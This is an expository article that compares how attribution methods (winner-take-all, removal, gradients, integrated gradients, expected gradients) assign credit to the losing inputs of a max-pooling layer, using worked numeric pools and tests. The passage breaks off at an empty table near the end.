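# How attribution methods credit the losing inputs of a max-pooling layer

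## What does max-pooling do, and what does it mean to credit its inputs?

Max-pooling is an operation in convolutional neural networks, which engineers use mostly on images. It splits a grid of numbers into small groups and passes on the largest number in each. Attribution methods divide a network's output among its inputs. If a network labels a photograph "boat", for example, an attribution method gives each pixel a number for how much it contributed to that label. Max-pooling makes this hard because the result for each group is its largest value, whatever the smaller values are. Researchers have proposed several rules for assigning credit within a group, and these rules give different answers even for a group of three numbers.

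### Feature maps and pools

A convolutional network processes an image by sliding filters across it. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The grid of results is a feature map. Training adjusts the weights until each filter responds to some pattern, such as a vertical edge, so a large number in the feature map means the pattern is strongly present there. Most networks then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Later layers repeat the process with feature maps in place of the image.

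A pooling layer shrinks a feature map. Like a convolutional layer, it slides a window across the grid, but the window has no weights to learn. The layer summarises each patch by its maximum or its average, as the *Pooling* section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains. The maximum is more common in practice, according to *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (2026).

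Slides from the same textbook, Dive into Deep Learning (2019), apply max-pooling with a 2 by 2 window to a feature map with the rows (0, 1, 2), (3, 4, 5) and (6, 7, 8). In the top left corner, the window covers 0, 1, 3 and 4, so max-pooling outputs 4, where average pooling would output 2. Moving the window one step at a time gives the full output, with the rows (4, 5) and (7, 8).

A pool is the group of values from which one maximum is taken, here 0, 1, 3 and 4. The largest is the winner, every other value is a loser, and the second largest is the runner-up. A loser's margin is the winner's value minus its own, so the runner-up 3 has a margin of 1. When windows overlap, as they do in this example, the same value can have different roles in different pools. The 4 in the middle of the grid is in all four windows, and it is the winner in the first and a loser in the other three.

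The layer keeps one number per pool and discards the size of the losers and the winner's position inside the window. The 3 in the first window could be anything from 0 to 4 and the output would still be 4. Designers often want to discard the position, because the output then stays the same when a pattern moves slightly, as long as its peak remains in the same window. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), which proposes a replacement, criticizes max-pooling as a "very primitive form of routing" that lets neurons ignore all but the most active feature detector in a pool.

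### Attribution, reference and completeness

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for a network that computes a function F of inputs x₁, …, xₙ. An attribution is a list of numbers a₁, …, aₙ, where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the output F(x), relative to a fixed input x′. This fixed input, called the baseline or reference, stands for "nothing there". The numbers aᵢ are also called credit.

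The definition needs a reference because people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A photograph has no obvious version with the cause removed, so somebody has to choose one. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is close to zero. They acknowledge that an image of pure noise would also signify the absence of objects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys other choices in use, including the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image.

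The credit each input gets depends heavily on the choice of reference. Sarpong and Commey take the function x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With the reference (0, 0), two well-known methods give each input a credit of 1/2. With the reference (1, 0), one of those methods gives all the credit to the second input, since only that input has changed. Both results are correct because they measure changes from different references.

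A pool's inputs are feature-map values rather than pixels, so these values need references too. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first paper on the attribution method DeepLIFT, gives every neuron a reference activation and measures credit against the difference from it. One way to find these reference activations is to feed the reference image through the network and record each neuron's output. Even a black image can produce nonzero outputs, because layers usually add constants, called biases, to their sums. Using zero as the reference for every pool input is therefore a simplification, but a reasonable one after a ReLU, where zero is the lowest possible value and means that the filter detected nothing.

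Most methods also aim at completeness, the requirement that the credits add up to the change in the output:

a₁ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness is also called efficiency, local accuracy or summation-to-delta, depending on the tradition a method comes from. Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as a sanity check that the accounting is comprehensive, which matters when someone uses the score as a quantity, as an insurer does with an estimated premium. It also gives the credits a unit, so a credit of 2 stands for 2 points of the output. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the credits.

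Completeness does not determine how credit is split among the inputs. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented volunteers with a maximum in the form of a story. Three men earn a shared profit that depends only on the highest score any of them gets in a quiz. The first man gets five questions right, the second four and the third none, so the profit is $5. How much of it is due to each man? In pooling terms, this is a pool with inputs (5, 4, 0), a reference of zero and an output of 5, referred to here as pool A. Completeness requires the three credits to total 5. The splits (5, 0, 0), (3, 2, 0) and even the indefensible (0, 5, 0) all meet this requirement.

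With so much left open, methods unsurprisingly differ on real networks too. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the methods rank the inputs in the same order. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which explanation is correct is usually the wrong question, because each explanation depends on its method's assumptions.

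### Why a sum divides itself and a maximum does not

There is little to argue about when each input adds the same amount to the output whatever the other inputs are. Suppose the three men were paid for all their correct answers together. The profit would be 5 + 4 + 0 = 9, and the credits would be 5, 4 and 0, since the second man adds 4 whether or not the first turns up. The same holds for any weighted sum. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the inputs are independent, the credit of an input in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. With a reference of zero, that becomes weight times value. Average pooling is a weighted sum, so on pool A, where it outputs 3, the inputs contribute 5/3, 4/3 and 0.

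The maximum behaves differently, which we can see by changing the inputs of pool A one at a time from their reference value of zero to their actual values.

| Input that joins | Already present | Rise in the sum | Rise in the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | nothing | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | the 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | nothing | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | the 5 | 4 | 0 |

The 4 adds 4 to the output if it comes first and nothing if it comes after the 5. The 5 adds 5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after the 4. The third input stays at zero and changes nothing in either column. Lundberg and Lee point out more generally that the effect of withholding one input depends on which others the model has, and that the order in which inputs are added matters for a non-linear model.

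Measuring each input separately does not solve this problem. If we add each input of pool A on its own, the output rises by 5, 4 and 0, for a total of 9, which is 4 more than the pool's actual output. If we remove each input while keeping the others, the output falls by 1, 0 and 0, for a total of 1, which is 4 less than the actual output. For a sum, both procedures give the same numbers, and those numbers add up to the output. In a maximum, unlike in a sum, "the contribution of the 4" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify which other inputs are present.

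The choice of reference can also determine whether a losing input gets credit. If the second input of pool A has a reference of 4 instead of 0, the output at the reference is 4, the change to explain is 1, and the second input is unchanged. Any method that gives unchanged inputs zero credit will then give that input none, regardless of how close it is to the maximum.

### Passing credit backward through the layers

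A real network has many layers between the pixels and the output, and many attribution methods handle them one at a time. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) describe the procedure in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. It starts with the whole score at the output and moves backward through the network. Each neuron divides its credit among the neurons that fed it, and each of those adds up the shares it receives. If every neuron gives away exactly what it received, the total stays the same from layer to layer, and the credits of the pixels sum to the score. They compare this to an electrical circuit, where as much current leaves each junction as enters it.

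In a small made-up network, the final score is 2p + 3q, where p is the output of max-pool A and q is the output of another pool. When p = 5 and q = 1, the score is 13.

1. The last layer is a weighted sum, so it divides itself: p receives 2 × 5 = 10 and q receives 3 × 1 = 3.
2. The 10 that p holds must now go to the inputs 5, 4 and 0. The arithmetic offers no guidance, so the method needs a rule. A winner-take-all rule gives (10, 0, 0). A proportional rule, which divides credit according to the size of the inputs, gives roughly (5.6, 4.4, 0).
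3. Below the pool lies a filter, which is again a weighted sum. Suppose the winner 5 arose from two pixels with the values 2 and 1 and the weights 1 and 3. The pixels contributed 2 and 3 to the 5, so under the winner-take-all rule they receive 4 and 6 of the 10.

A rule for max-pooling is one local step, the second in the list, in a longer computation, but it affects credit all the way down to the pixels. Under the winner-take-all rule, a pixel that feeds only the 4 receives no credit from this pool, and no rule in a lower layer can restore the lost credit. The final heatmap, the image in which colour shows credit, can therefore leave that pixel blank even if the filter responded there at four fifths of the winner's strength.

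Tracking credit through a network resembles computing gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the second DeepLIFT paper, defines a multiplier as an input's credit divided by its difference from its reference. Multipliers combine by a chain rule, just as derivatives do. In the example, the multiplier from p to the score is 2 and the winner-take-all multiplier from the 5 to p is 1. Their product is 2, and 2 × 5 gives back the credit of 10. When an input reaches the output by several paths, as the 4 in the textbook grid does through its four windows, the method adds up the products along all of them, as *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) sets out. The chain rule lets a designer write a rule for each kind of layer separately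 and combine the rules afterwards, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) points out.

Multipliers measure finite steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues show that chaining finite steps can give different credits to two networks that compute the same function. They also observe that backward methods differ in how they treat particular functions, including max-pooling. This disagreement continues. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts many backward methods as games on the network's graph, sends all the credit at a max-pooling step to the winning input, whereas Montavon and colleagues recommend a proportional split.

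Other methods treat the network as a single function, without stepping through its layers, and study how its output responds to changes in the input. A maximum of three numbers is also a function, so these methods apply to a pool by itself, and all the methods can be compared on a single pool. The credit they assign there can then serve as the local rule in a backward pass. Lundberg and Lee build one of their methods this way, from solutions for small components such as max-pooling.

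### Three pools and one question

Pool A alone is not enough to tell the rules apart, because a rule may give its runner-up substantial credit for reasons unrelated to how close the runner-up's value is to the winner's. Pool B lowers the runner-up from 4 to 1. Pool C keeps the runner-up at 4 and raises the winner from 5 to 9. All references are zero, so under completeness the credits in each pool sum to its output.

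| Pool | Inputs | Output | Margin of the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 4, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| B | (5, 1, 0) | 5 | 4 |
| C | (9, 4, 0) | 9 | 5 |

Pools A and B have the same output and the same total credit. Only the runner-up differs, so any difference in the credits must come from it. But the runner-up in B both has a smaller value and is further behind the winner, and either could explain a lower credit. Pool C separates the two explanations because its runner-up has the same value as in A but is much further from winning. A rule that depends only on a loser's own value therefore gives the runner-up the same credit in A and C.

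In pool A, the inputs 4 and 0 both lose, and the output would be 5 without either of them. But the 4 is 1 below the maximum, while the 0 is equal to its reference value. The question is which attribution methods give these two losing inputs credits that reflect this difference, and whether the difference is still visible when the pool is one of thousands in a trained network.

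## When has a losing input nearly won, and should it get credit?

A winner-take-all rule gives every losing input zero credit, however close it came to winning. In pool A (5, 4, 0), the 4 nearly won, while the 0 means the filter detected nothing. In pool C (9, 4, 0), the 4 was far behind. The credits are (5, 0, 0) in pool A and (9, 0, 0) in pool C, so anyone who sees only the credits cannot tell these three cases apart.

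Giving a losing input zero credit is defensible if the zero means that none of the output came from that input, but it is misleading if readers think the network found nothing in that part of the image.

### How close is close?

A losing input's margin is M − x, where x is its value and M is the largest value in the pool. If the other inputs stay fixed, the loser has to rise by more than this margin to increase the output. The 0 in pool A and the 4 in pool C both have a margin of 5, even though the filter behind the 4 responded and the filter behind the 0 did not. The margin distinguishes a narrow loss from a wide one, but we also need the loser's value to tell whether its filter responded at all.

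A margin also means little without a scale. A margin of 1 is 20% of the winner's value when 4 loses to 5, but only 0.2% when 499 loses to 500. The units of a feature map are also arbitrary. If a filter's weights and bias were multiplied by 100 and the next layer's weights on its output were divided by 100, the network would compute the same function, because ReLU and max-pooling both scale with their inputs. But pool A would become (500, 400, 0), and its margin would grow from 1 to 100.

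Dividing the margin by the winner's value makes it independent of units. Pool A gives 0.2 before and after the rescaling, and pool C gives 0.56. Another option is to divide the margin by the noise in the values. *Playing the Network Backward* includes an optional setting of this kind for a different decision, whether a neuron's value clears the ReLU threshold of zero. It divides the neuron's estimated value by the standard deviation of the noise and converts the result into a probability. The same idea works for a margin. If each input has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the 4 overtakes the 5 in pool A about 24% of the time, but the 9 in pool C only about 0.02% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the 4 practically never overtakes even the 5.

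Psychologists have met the same problem in studying when people say something "almost" happened. In *Understanding “almost”*, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum propose that an outcome almost happened if a small change to the relevant cause would have brought it about. They showed 40 people drawings of a boy throwing a ball toward a target. In two drawings, a wall stood in the way and the ball stopped at the same spot, but one throw needed only slightly more force to reach the target while the other needed much more. Across eight drawings, people's ratings of "almost reached" correlated at 0.94 with the extra force needed and 0.82 with the remaining distance. Both correlations are high, so this is modest evidence that distance alone is the wrong measure.

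A losing input's margin is the amount by which it falls short of the winner, and the change to the image needed to close that margin depends on the filter's weights. If a filter gives a pixel a weight of 3, brightening that pixel by a third of a unit closes a margin of 1, provided the pixel does not also feed the winner. With a weight of 0.1, the pixel would have to brighten by ten units. Two losers with equal margins in different feature maps can therefore need very different changes to the image to win.

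The margin also doesn't reflect what usually happens. *Propensities and Counterfactuals* (Kahneman and Varey, 2012, first published in 1990) distinguishes an outcome's probability before an episode starts from its probability as the episode unfolds. Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum report that, on Kahneman and Varey's account, only the probability during the episode affects judgments of "almost". Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum's own results are mixed. Telling people in a caption how well a thrower normally did had no effect. But when people saw a darts player's practice throws, they were more willing to say that he had almost hit the centre if his practice had gone badly. A filter that wins its pool on most images and one that hardly ever wins can both lose by 1. Treating them alike seems an acceptable choice for explaining a single output.

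How fast a score should fall with distance is also a choice. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In an election won 6–5, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. In an election won 11–0, five other votes must switch before a given voter's vote is decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls this definition "naive" and suggests that 1/2ᵏ sometimes fits intuition better. That would reduce the 1/6 to 1/32, and the facts of the election don't determine which number is right.

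### Three tests

The three tests below check whether a rule's scores contain any information about a near win. They use only the raw values, so we don't have to choose a scale first.

- The presence test compares the two losers in pool A. Do the 4 and the 0 get different scores?
- The margin test keeps the loser at 4 and raises the winner from 5 to 9, which turns pool A into pool C. Does the loser's score respond? To indicate a near win, it should be higher in pool A.
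- The tie test moves one input past another, for example from (5, 4.99, 0) to (5, 5.01, 0). Do all the scores change only slightly?

The winner-take-all rule fails all three. It gives 0 to both losers in pool A and to the 4 in pool C. Its credits jump from (5, 0, 0) to (0, 5.01, 0) at the tie.

A rule that credits each input with its own value would pass the presence and tie tests but fail the margin test, because it would give the input 4 a credit of 4 in both pools.

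A set of scores can also pass all three tests without dividing credit sensibly. For example, the closeness score 1 − margin/M is an input's value as a fraction of the winner's. It gives the 4 a score of 0.8 in pool A and 0.44 in pool C, gives the 0 nothing, and changes smoothly at a tie. But it gives every winner 1, whether the output is 5 or 9. The tests check whether the scores contain information about near wins, and whether losers deserve credit needs a separate argument.

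### Removing one input at a time

The argument against crediting a losing input is that removing it leaves the output unchanged. This argument has a basis in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory, describing a cause as "something that makes a difference" compared with what would have happened without it. By that standard, the 4 in pool A caused none of the output.

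Removal turns this idea into an attribution method: an input's score is the fall in the output when that input alone goes to zero.

| Pool | Output | Output without the winner | Winner's score | Runner-up's score | Third input's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 4, 0) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C (9, 4, 0) | 9 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Removal gives the losers a score of 0 in both pools, so it fails the presence test, and the losers' scores also fail the margin test. But the winner's score equals the margin by which the runner-up lost, 1 in pool A and 5 in pool C, so a near win shows up as a low score for the winner. Removal passes the tie test, because the winner's score shrinks to zero as the runner-up's value approaches the winner's, and the new winner's score then grows from zero.

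These scores alone are not enough to identify a near win. The pool (1, 0, 0) has the same scores as pool A, (1, 0, 0), although its losing inputs are both 0. The output distinguishes the two pools, because subtracting the winner's score from it gives the runner-up's value, which is 5 − 1 = 4 in pool A and 1 − 1 = 0 in the other pool. This does not show which input is the runner-up, since (5, 0, 4) has the same output and scores as pool A. On a heatmap of pool A's scores, the winner would look faint and the runner-up would be invisible.

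Chockler and Halpern's measure gives a similar pattern in a standard example from the philosophy of causation, where a backup cause lowers the responsibility of the cause that acted but gets none itself. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the outcome depends on her throw only if we first take away Billy's. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0.

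The margin matters again if an input is changed by a small amount instead of removed. Lewis later proposed that one event influences another if modest alterations to the first would alter the second. In one of his examples, a major and a sergeant shout the same order at the same moment. The soldiers obey the higher rank, so altering the major's order changes what they do and altering the sergeant's does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the objection that the soldiers would have obeyed the sergeant if he had shouted a different order earlier. Lewis has to reply that this alteration is too distant to count, so he needs a way to measure distance.

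For a pool, the margin is that measure, up to a choice of scale. Raising the 4 in pool A by 1 or less changes nothing, but raising it by 2 lifts the output from 5 to 6. The 4 in pool C has to rise by more than 5 to change the output. So even on a difference-making theory, if changes of up to 2 count as modest, the 4 in pool A has some influence and the 4 in pool C has none.

### The case for credit

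One argument for giving losers credit is that inputs can tie. In the pool (5, 5, 0), giving all the credit to one of the 5s seems unfair. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, points out that patches of identical pixels are common in image data such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At a pool of four equal values, the derivative of the maximum is not unique. A program can legitimately return (1, 0, 0, 0) or (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and the standard software libraries choose the first tied input in reading order. If credit follows that choice, tied inputs get different credit only because of their positions in the window.

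Equal treatment alone does not require giving the tied inputs any credit. Removal treats them equally by giving both 0, because removing either one leaves the maximum unchanged. To get a positive credit, we also need completeness, which is open to dispute. If we assume completeness and give no credit to the input that stayed at its reference, the two 5s must get 2.5 each.

The next premise is that scores should not jump when the input hardly changes, which Montavon and colleagues propose as a criterion for good explanations. Suppose one input is 5 and the other rises from 4.99 to 5.01. Under the winner-take-all rule, the output changes by only 0.01, but about 5 points of credit move from the first input to the second. Imperceptible noise could cause this. If tied inputs get 2.5 each and credit cannot jump, an input of 4.99 must get close to 2.5.

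Together, these premises prove that some losing inputs get credit, but not that the 4 in pool A does. A rule could satisfy every premise while sharing credit only between inputs within 0.1 of each other, with the loser's share fading smoothly to zero as the gap grows to 0.1. How far apart two inputs can be and still share credit is again the question of scale.

Not everyone accepts that jumps in credit are a fault. In Chockler and Halpern's simplest model of the bottle, which does not represent which rock lands first, Suzy's and Billy's throws are both causes, and each has a responsibility of 1/2 under their formula. Once the model specifies that Suzy's rock lands first, Billy's responsibility is 0, however soon after hers his rock would land. A defender of winner-take-all could likewise argue that the winner of a pool changes at a tie, so the credit should change too.

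The third premise is that a loser is a backup, and that an explanation should mention backups. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes this case for research that disables a network's internal components one at a time. If two components can each produce an effect alone, disabling either one changes little, and a researcher may conclude that neither matters. Researchers have also found components in language models that take over only after another one stops working, and this method will miss them. Mueller argues that these omissions could bias the overall picture, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

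Mueller also concedes that when several causes produce the same effect in a neural network, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. A maximum is an exception by design, because a losing input's individual effect is exactly zero.

One of Mueller's suggested remedies, disabling components in combination, is easy to try on a pool. If we remove the 5 from pool A and then the 4, the output goes from 5 to 4 to 0, so the 4 is worth 4 as a backup. In pool C the output goes from 9 to 4 to 0, and the 4 is again worth 4. This score passes the presence test but fails the margin test, because it measures how much the backup could supply, not how close it came to winning. An engineer who plans to delete the winning filter needs the backup's value, while someone who worries that noise might change the winner needs the margin.

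Mueller also proposes raising a component's value as well as disabling it. Adding 2 to the 4 raises the output by 1 in pool A but doesn't change it in pool C. Adding 2 to the 0 in pool A doesn't change the output either. This separates the near win from the other two kinds of loss, but only if we add more than 1.

### What happened and what could have happened

A critic can accept all these calculations and still refuse the losers credit. The 4 would have won if it had been slightly larger or if the 5 had been missing, but neither was the case. Attribution is supposed to explain the output the network actually produced, which was 5 because one input was 5.

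Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum found that people make a similar distinction. They showed 80 people, in two groups, clips of a white billiard ball that might knock a black ball through a gate. When the white ball narrowly missed the black one, one group tended to agree that a slightly different path would have sent the black ball through, but the other group tended to deny that the white ball had "almost caused" this. The second group accepted "almost caused" only when the white ball had made a difference and the black ball nearly went through the gate. The comparison with max-pooling is loose, but the finding suggests that people ordinarily don't give even partial causal credit for nearly having an effect.

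The critic's reply seems right about the backup argument, which is explicitly about a situation that did not arise. It is weaker against the argument from ties. In the pool (5, 5, 0), nothing makes one 5 the source of the output and the other irrelevant, so a rule that gives all the credit to one of them draws a distinction that the computation doesn't support. In pool A, a larger input than the 4 determined the output, so the case for crediting the 4 depends on how far the reasoning about ties should extend to inputs that are merely close.

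## What do gradients and integrated gradients give a losing input?

A gradient measures how the output responds when one input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. For a maximum, this is an even stricter standard than removal, because no tiny change to a losing input affects the output. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along the path from the reference to the actual values. For a single pool with a reference of zero, it still gives the winner all the credit. A loser can get credit when the inputs start from different references, but mainly for having been the largest input earlier on the path.

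### The gradient of a maximum

In pool A, with inputs (5, 4, 0), a small change to the 5 changes the output by the same amount. Changing the 4 by less than 1 has no effect on the output, and neither does a small change to the 0. The gradient is therefore (1, 0, 0). For the same reason, the gradient in any pool without a tie for first place is 1 for the winner and 0 for every loser.

The gradient doesn't exist at a tie. In (5, 5, 0), raising either 5 raises the output, but lowering either one leaves the output unchanged. Software therefore uses a convention, such as the reading-order rule that Boustany describes.

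A gradient is a rate of change, so it isn't measured in units of credit. Gradient times input, a simple attribution method, multiplies each gradient by the input's value.

| Pool | Inputs | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 4, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |
| B | (5, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |
| C | (9, 4, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (9, 0, 0) |

Gradient times input gives the same credits as the winner-take-all rule, so it fails all three tests. The gradient fails them too, since it gives every loser 0 and jumps from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) when the second input overtakes the first. The gradient is even less informative than removing one input at a time, because the winner's gradient is 1 whether it wins by 1 or by 5, while removal gives the winner a low score after a narrow win.

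### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to fix a problem similar to the one losing inputs have. Their example is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives x no credit, even though x is the only input and the output has risen by 1. The output is also flat around the 4 in pool A, so it seems reasonable to hope that integrated gradients would help there.

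Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the reference x′ to the actual values x. At a fraction t of the way, the inputs are x′ + t(x − x′). The credit of input i is

aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The integral is the average gradient along the path, so an input's credit is its total change times that average. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is therefore 1/2, and the credit is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the whole rise in the output. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness in general because the inputs' contributions at each point add up to the rate at which the output changes along the path.

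For a maximum, the formula becomes much simpler. Call the largest input at any point on the path the leader. The leader's gradient is 1 and every other input's is 0, so the average gradient of an input is the fraction of the path on which it leads:

credit of input i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (fraction of the path on which i leads)

Each input changes at a constant rate, so this is also how much it changes while it leads. Its changes while another input leads receive no credit. An input can lead on only one stretch of a straight path, because it loses the lead only to an input that is rising faster, and it can't catch up with that input again.

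### From a shared reference, the winner takes all

With a reference of zero, pool A's inputs are (5t, 4t, 0) at a fraction t of the way along the path. The first input is the largest for every t above 0, so integrated gradients gives credits of (5, 0, 0), the same as gradient times input.

With a reference of zero, integrated gradients is a winner-take-all rule, however small the winner's margin, so it fails all three tests. The path from zero multiplies all the inputs by the same positive number t, which doesn't change their order, so the same input is largest along the whole path. In the pool (5, 4.9, 0), for example, 5t is always larger than 4.9t, so the 4.9 gets no credit.

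The same result holds for any baseline that sets every input to the same value c, not just zero. At point t on the path, the gap between any two inputs is t times their final gap, so their order never changes. The winner gets the output minus c, and the losers get zero credit.

An exact tie is the exception, because the formula then has no value. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives the example of a maximum of two inputs that move from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the gradient does not exist anywhere on the path. The paper also studies a rounded maximum, which replaces the ReLU in max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b with softplus, a smooth approximation. As the softplus curve gets sharper, the credits approach those of the true maximum, provided that the inputs are not tied along any stretch of the path. For (5, 4.9), they approach (5, 0). The rounded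 maximum is symmetric in its two inputs, so for (5, 5) each gets 2.5, however sharp the curve.

Integrated gradients is the network version of the Aumann–Shapley method from economics, which divides the cost of a joint project among its participants. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, proved that exactly one method satisfies a standard set of axioms on piecewise linear cost functions. These functions can have corners, and the maximum is one of them.

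### Networks that scale with their input

The argument about order is a special case of a result for whole networks in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021). If multiplying every input of a network by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, then the network's gradient is the same at every point on the path from zero to the input, except at zero. The average gradient along the path therefore equals the gradient at the input, so integrated gradients gives the same credits as gradient times input.

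Weighted sums, ReLU and max-pooling all scale in this way, but biases do not, since a bias stays the same when the input shrinks. The result therefore covers any network made of these layers without biases. If we explain such a network's output relative to a black image, every max-pooling layer passes credit only to its winners, however many layers the network has.

To test the result, Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers with and without biases on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then measured the average relative difference between the credits from the two methods.

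| Network | Difference with biases | Difference without biases | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

The small differences without biases come from approximating the integral with a finite number of steps. With biases, the two methods give very different credits. These figures cover every source of disagreement, including ReLUs that switch on partway along the path, so they don't measure how often a pool's winning input changed.

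Biases can change how the credit is divided, because they can bend the path that a pool's inputs follow. Suppose that pool A lies deeper in a network and has the reference (0, 0, 0). A negative bias in an earlier layer keeps the first value at 0 for half of the path, and then it climbs steadily to 5. The second value climbs steadily from 0 to 4 over the whole path. The first catches up five sixths of the way along, when both are 3.33. The second value is the maximum until then, so it gets 3.33 of the credit, and the first value, which wins in the end, gets 1.67. The loser therefore gets two thirds of the credit, even though the final values and references are still those of pool A.

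The path from a black image consists of copies of the photograph, from very dark to full brightness. Hesse and colleagues found that darkening images this way sharply reduced the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet but did not affect the version without biases. So the path can add new information about the ordinary network, but in the version without biases it only repeats what the final gradient shows. This result also depends on starting from zero, and *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) notes that it does not directly extend to other starting points.

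### When the loser starts ahead

Taken alone, the first two inputs of pool A are (5, 4). If their reference is (0, 3), the output rises from 3 to 5, so there are 2 points of credit to divide. At a fraction t of the way from the reference to the actual inputs, the inputs are 5t and 3 + t. Both equal 3.75 when t = 0.75. The second input is larger for the first three quarters of the path and rises by 1 over the whole path, so its credit is 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. The first input is larger for the remaining quarter and rises by 5 over the whole path, so its credit is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25.

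If the second input ends at 1 instead, it falls by 2 over the path but still leads until t = 3/7, so its credit is −2 × 3/7, or about −0.86. The winner gets about 2.86, and the total is again 2. The loser's credit is negative because the output fell from 3 to about 2.14 while that input was leading.

For any two inputs, a loser that starts ahead by h and finishes behind by a margin m leads for h/(h + m) of the path. Its credit is

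(change in the loser) × h / (h + m)

A loser that starts level or behind never leads and gets nothing.

This formula does depend on the margin. With the reference (0, 3), the 4 gets 0.75 when it loses to 5 and only 0.375 when it loses to 9, so integrated gradients passes the margin test. The credits also change smoothly at a tie. They are about (0.02, 1.98) for the inputs (5, 4.99) and (0, 2.01) for (5, 5.01), since the second input is larger along nearly all of the path in the first case and all of it in the second.

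But a narrow margin is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high credit. With inputs (5, 4.9) and reference (3, 0), the 4.9 gets nothing because it starts behind and never leads. With inputs (9, 4) and reference (0, 1), the 4 gets 0.5, but with inputs (5, 4) and reference (0, 3.9), it gets only 0.08. The second 4 came much closer to winning and led for longer, but it rose by only 0.1 from its reference value. Integrated gradients credits a loser for how much it changed the output while it led. A narrow margin matters only because it lets a loser that starts ahead keep the lead for longer.

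A black reference image usually gives all the inputs of a pool the same reference value. A pool normally takes neighbouring values from one feature map, all computed with the same filter and bias. On an image of uniform colour, the filter produces the same value everywhere except near the edges. References like (0, 3) need an uneven reference image, such as a blurred copy of the photograph or a different photograph.

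When the lead does change, programs have to approximate the point where it happens by computing the gradient at evenly spaced steps and averaging the results. For (5, 4) with the reference (0, 3), ten steps give credits of 1.5 and 0.7, which add up to 2.2 instead of 2. Fifty steps give 1.3 and 0.74, totaling 2.04. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this total and adding more steps if it is too far off. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%.

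### Averaging over many references

Because the credits depend so heavily on the reference, one response is to use many references. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed expected gradients, which averages the credits from integrated gradients over references drawn from the training data. In practice, the method draws a random reference and a random point on the path for each gradient, so it avoids computing a full integral for every reference.

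The original motive was that an input equal to its reference gets no credit. If the reference is a black image, black pixels get no credit even when the object in the photograph is black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, but if the reference is also 0, that reading gets no credit for the model's prediction of danger.

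For a max pool, averaging over references includes some where the losing input starts ahead of the winning one. Suppose the references (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) are equally likely, as if a pattern of strength 3 appeared equally often in each position. The pool outputs 3 for every reference, and the average credits are as follows.

| Pool | Winner | Runner-up | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
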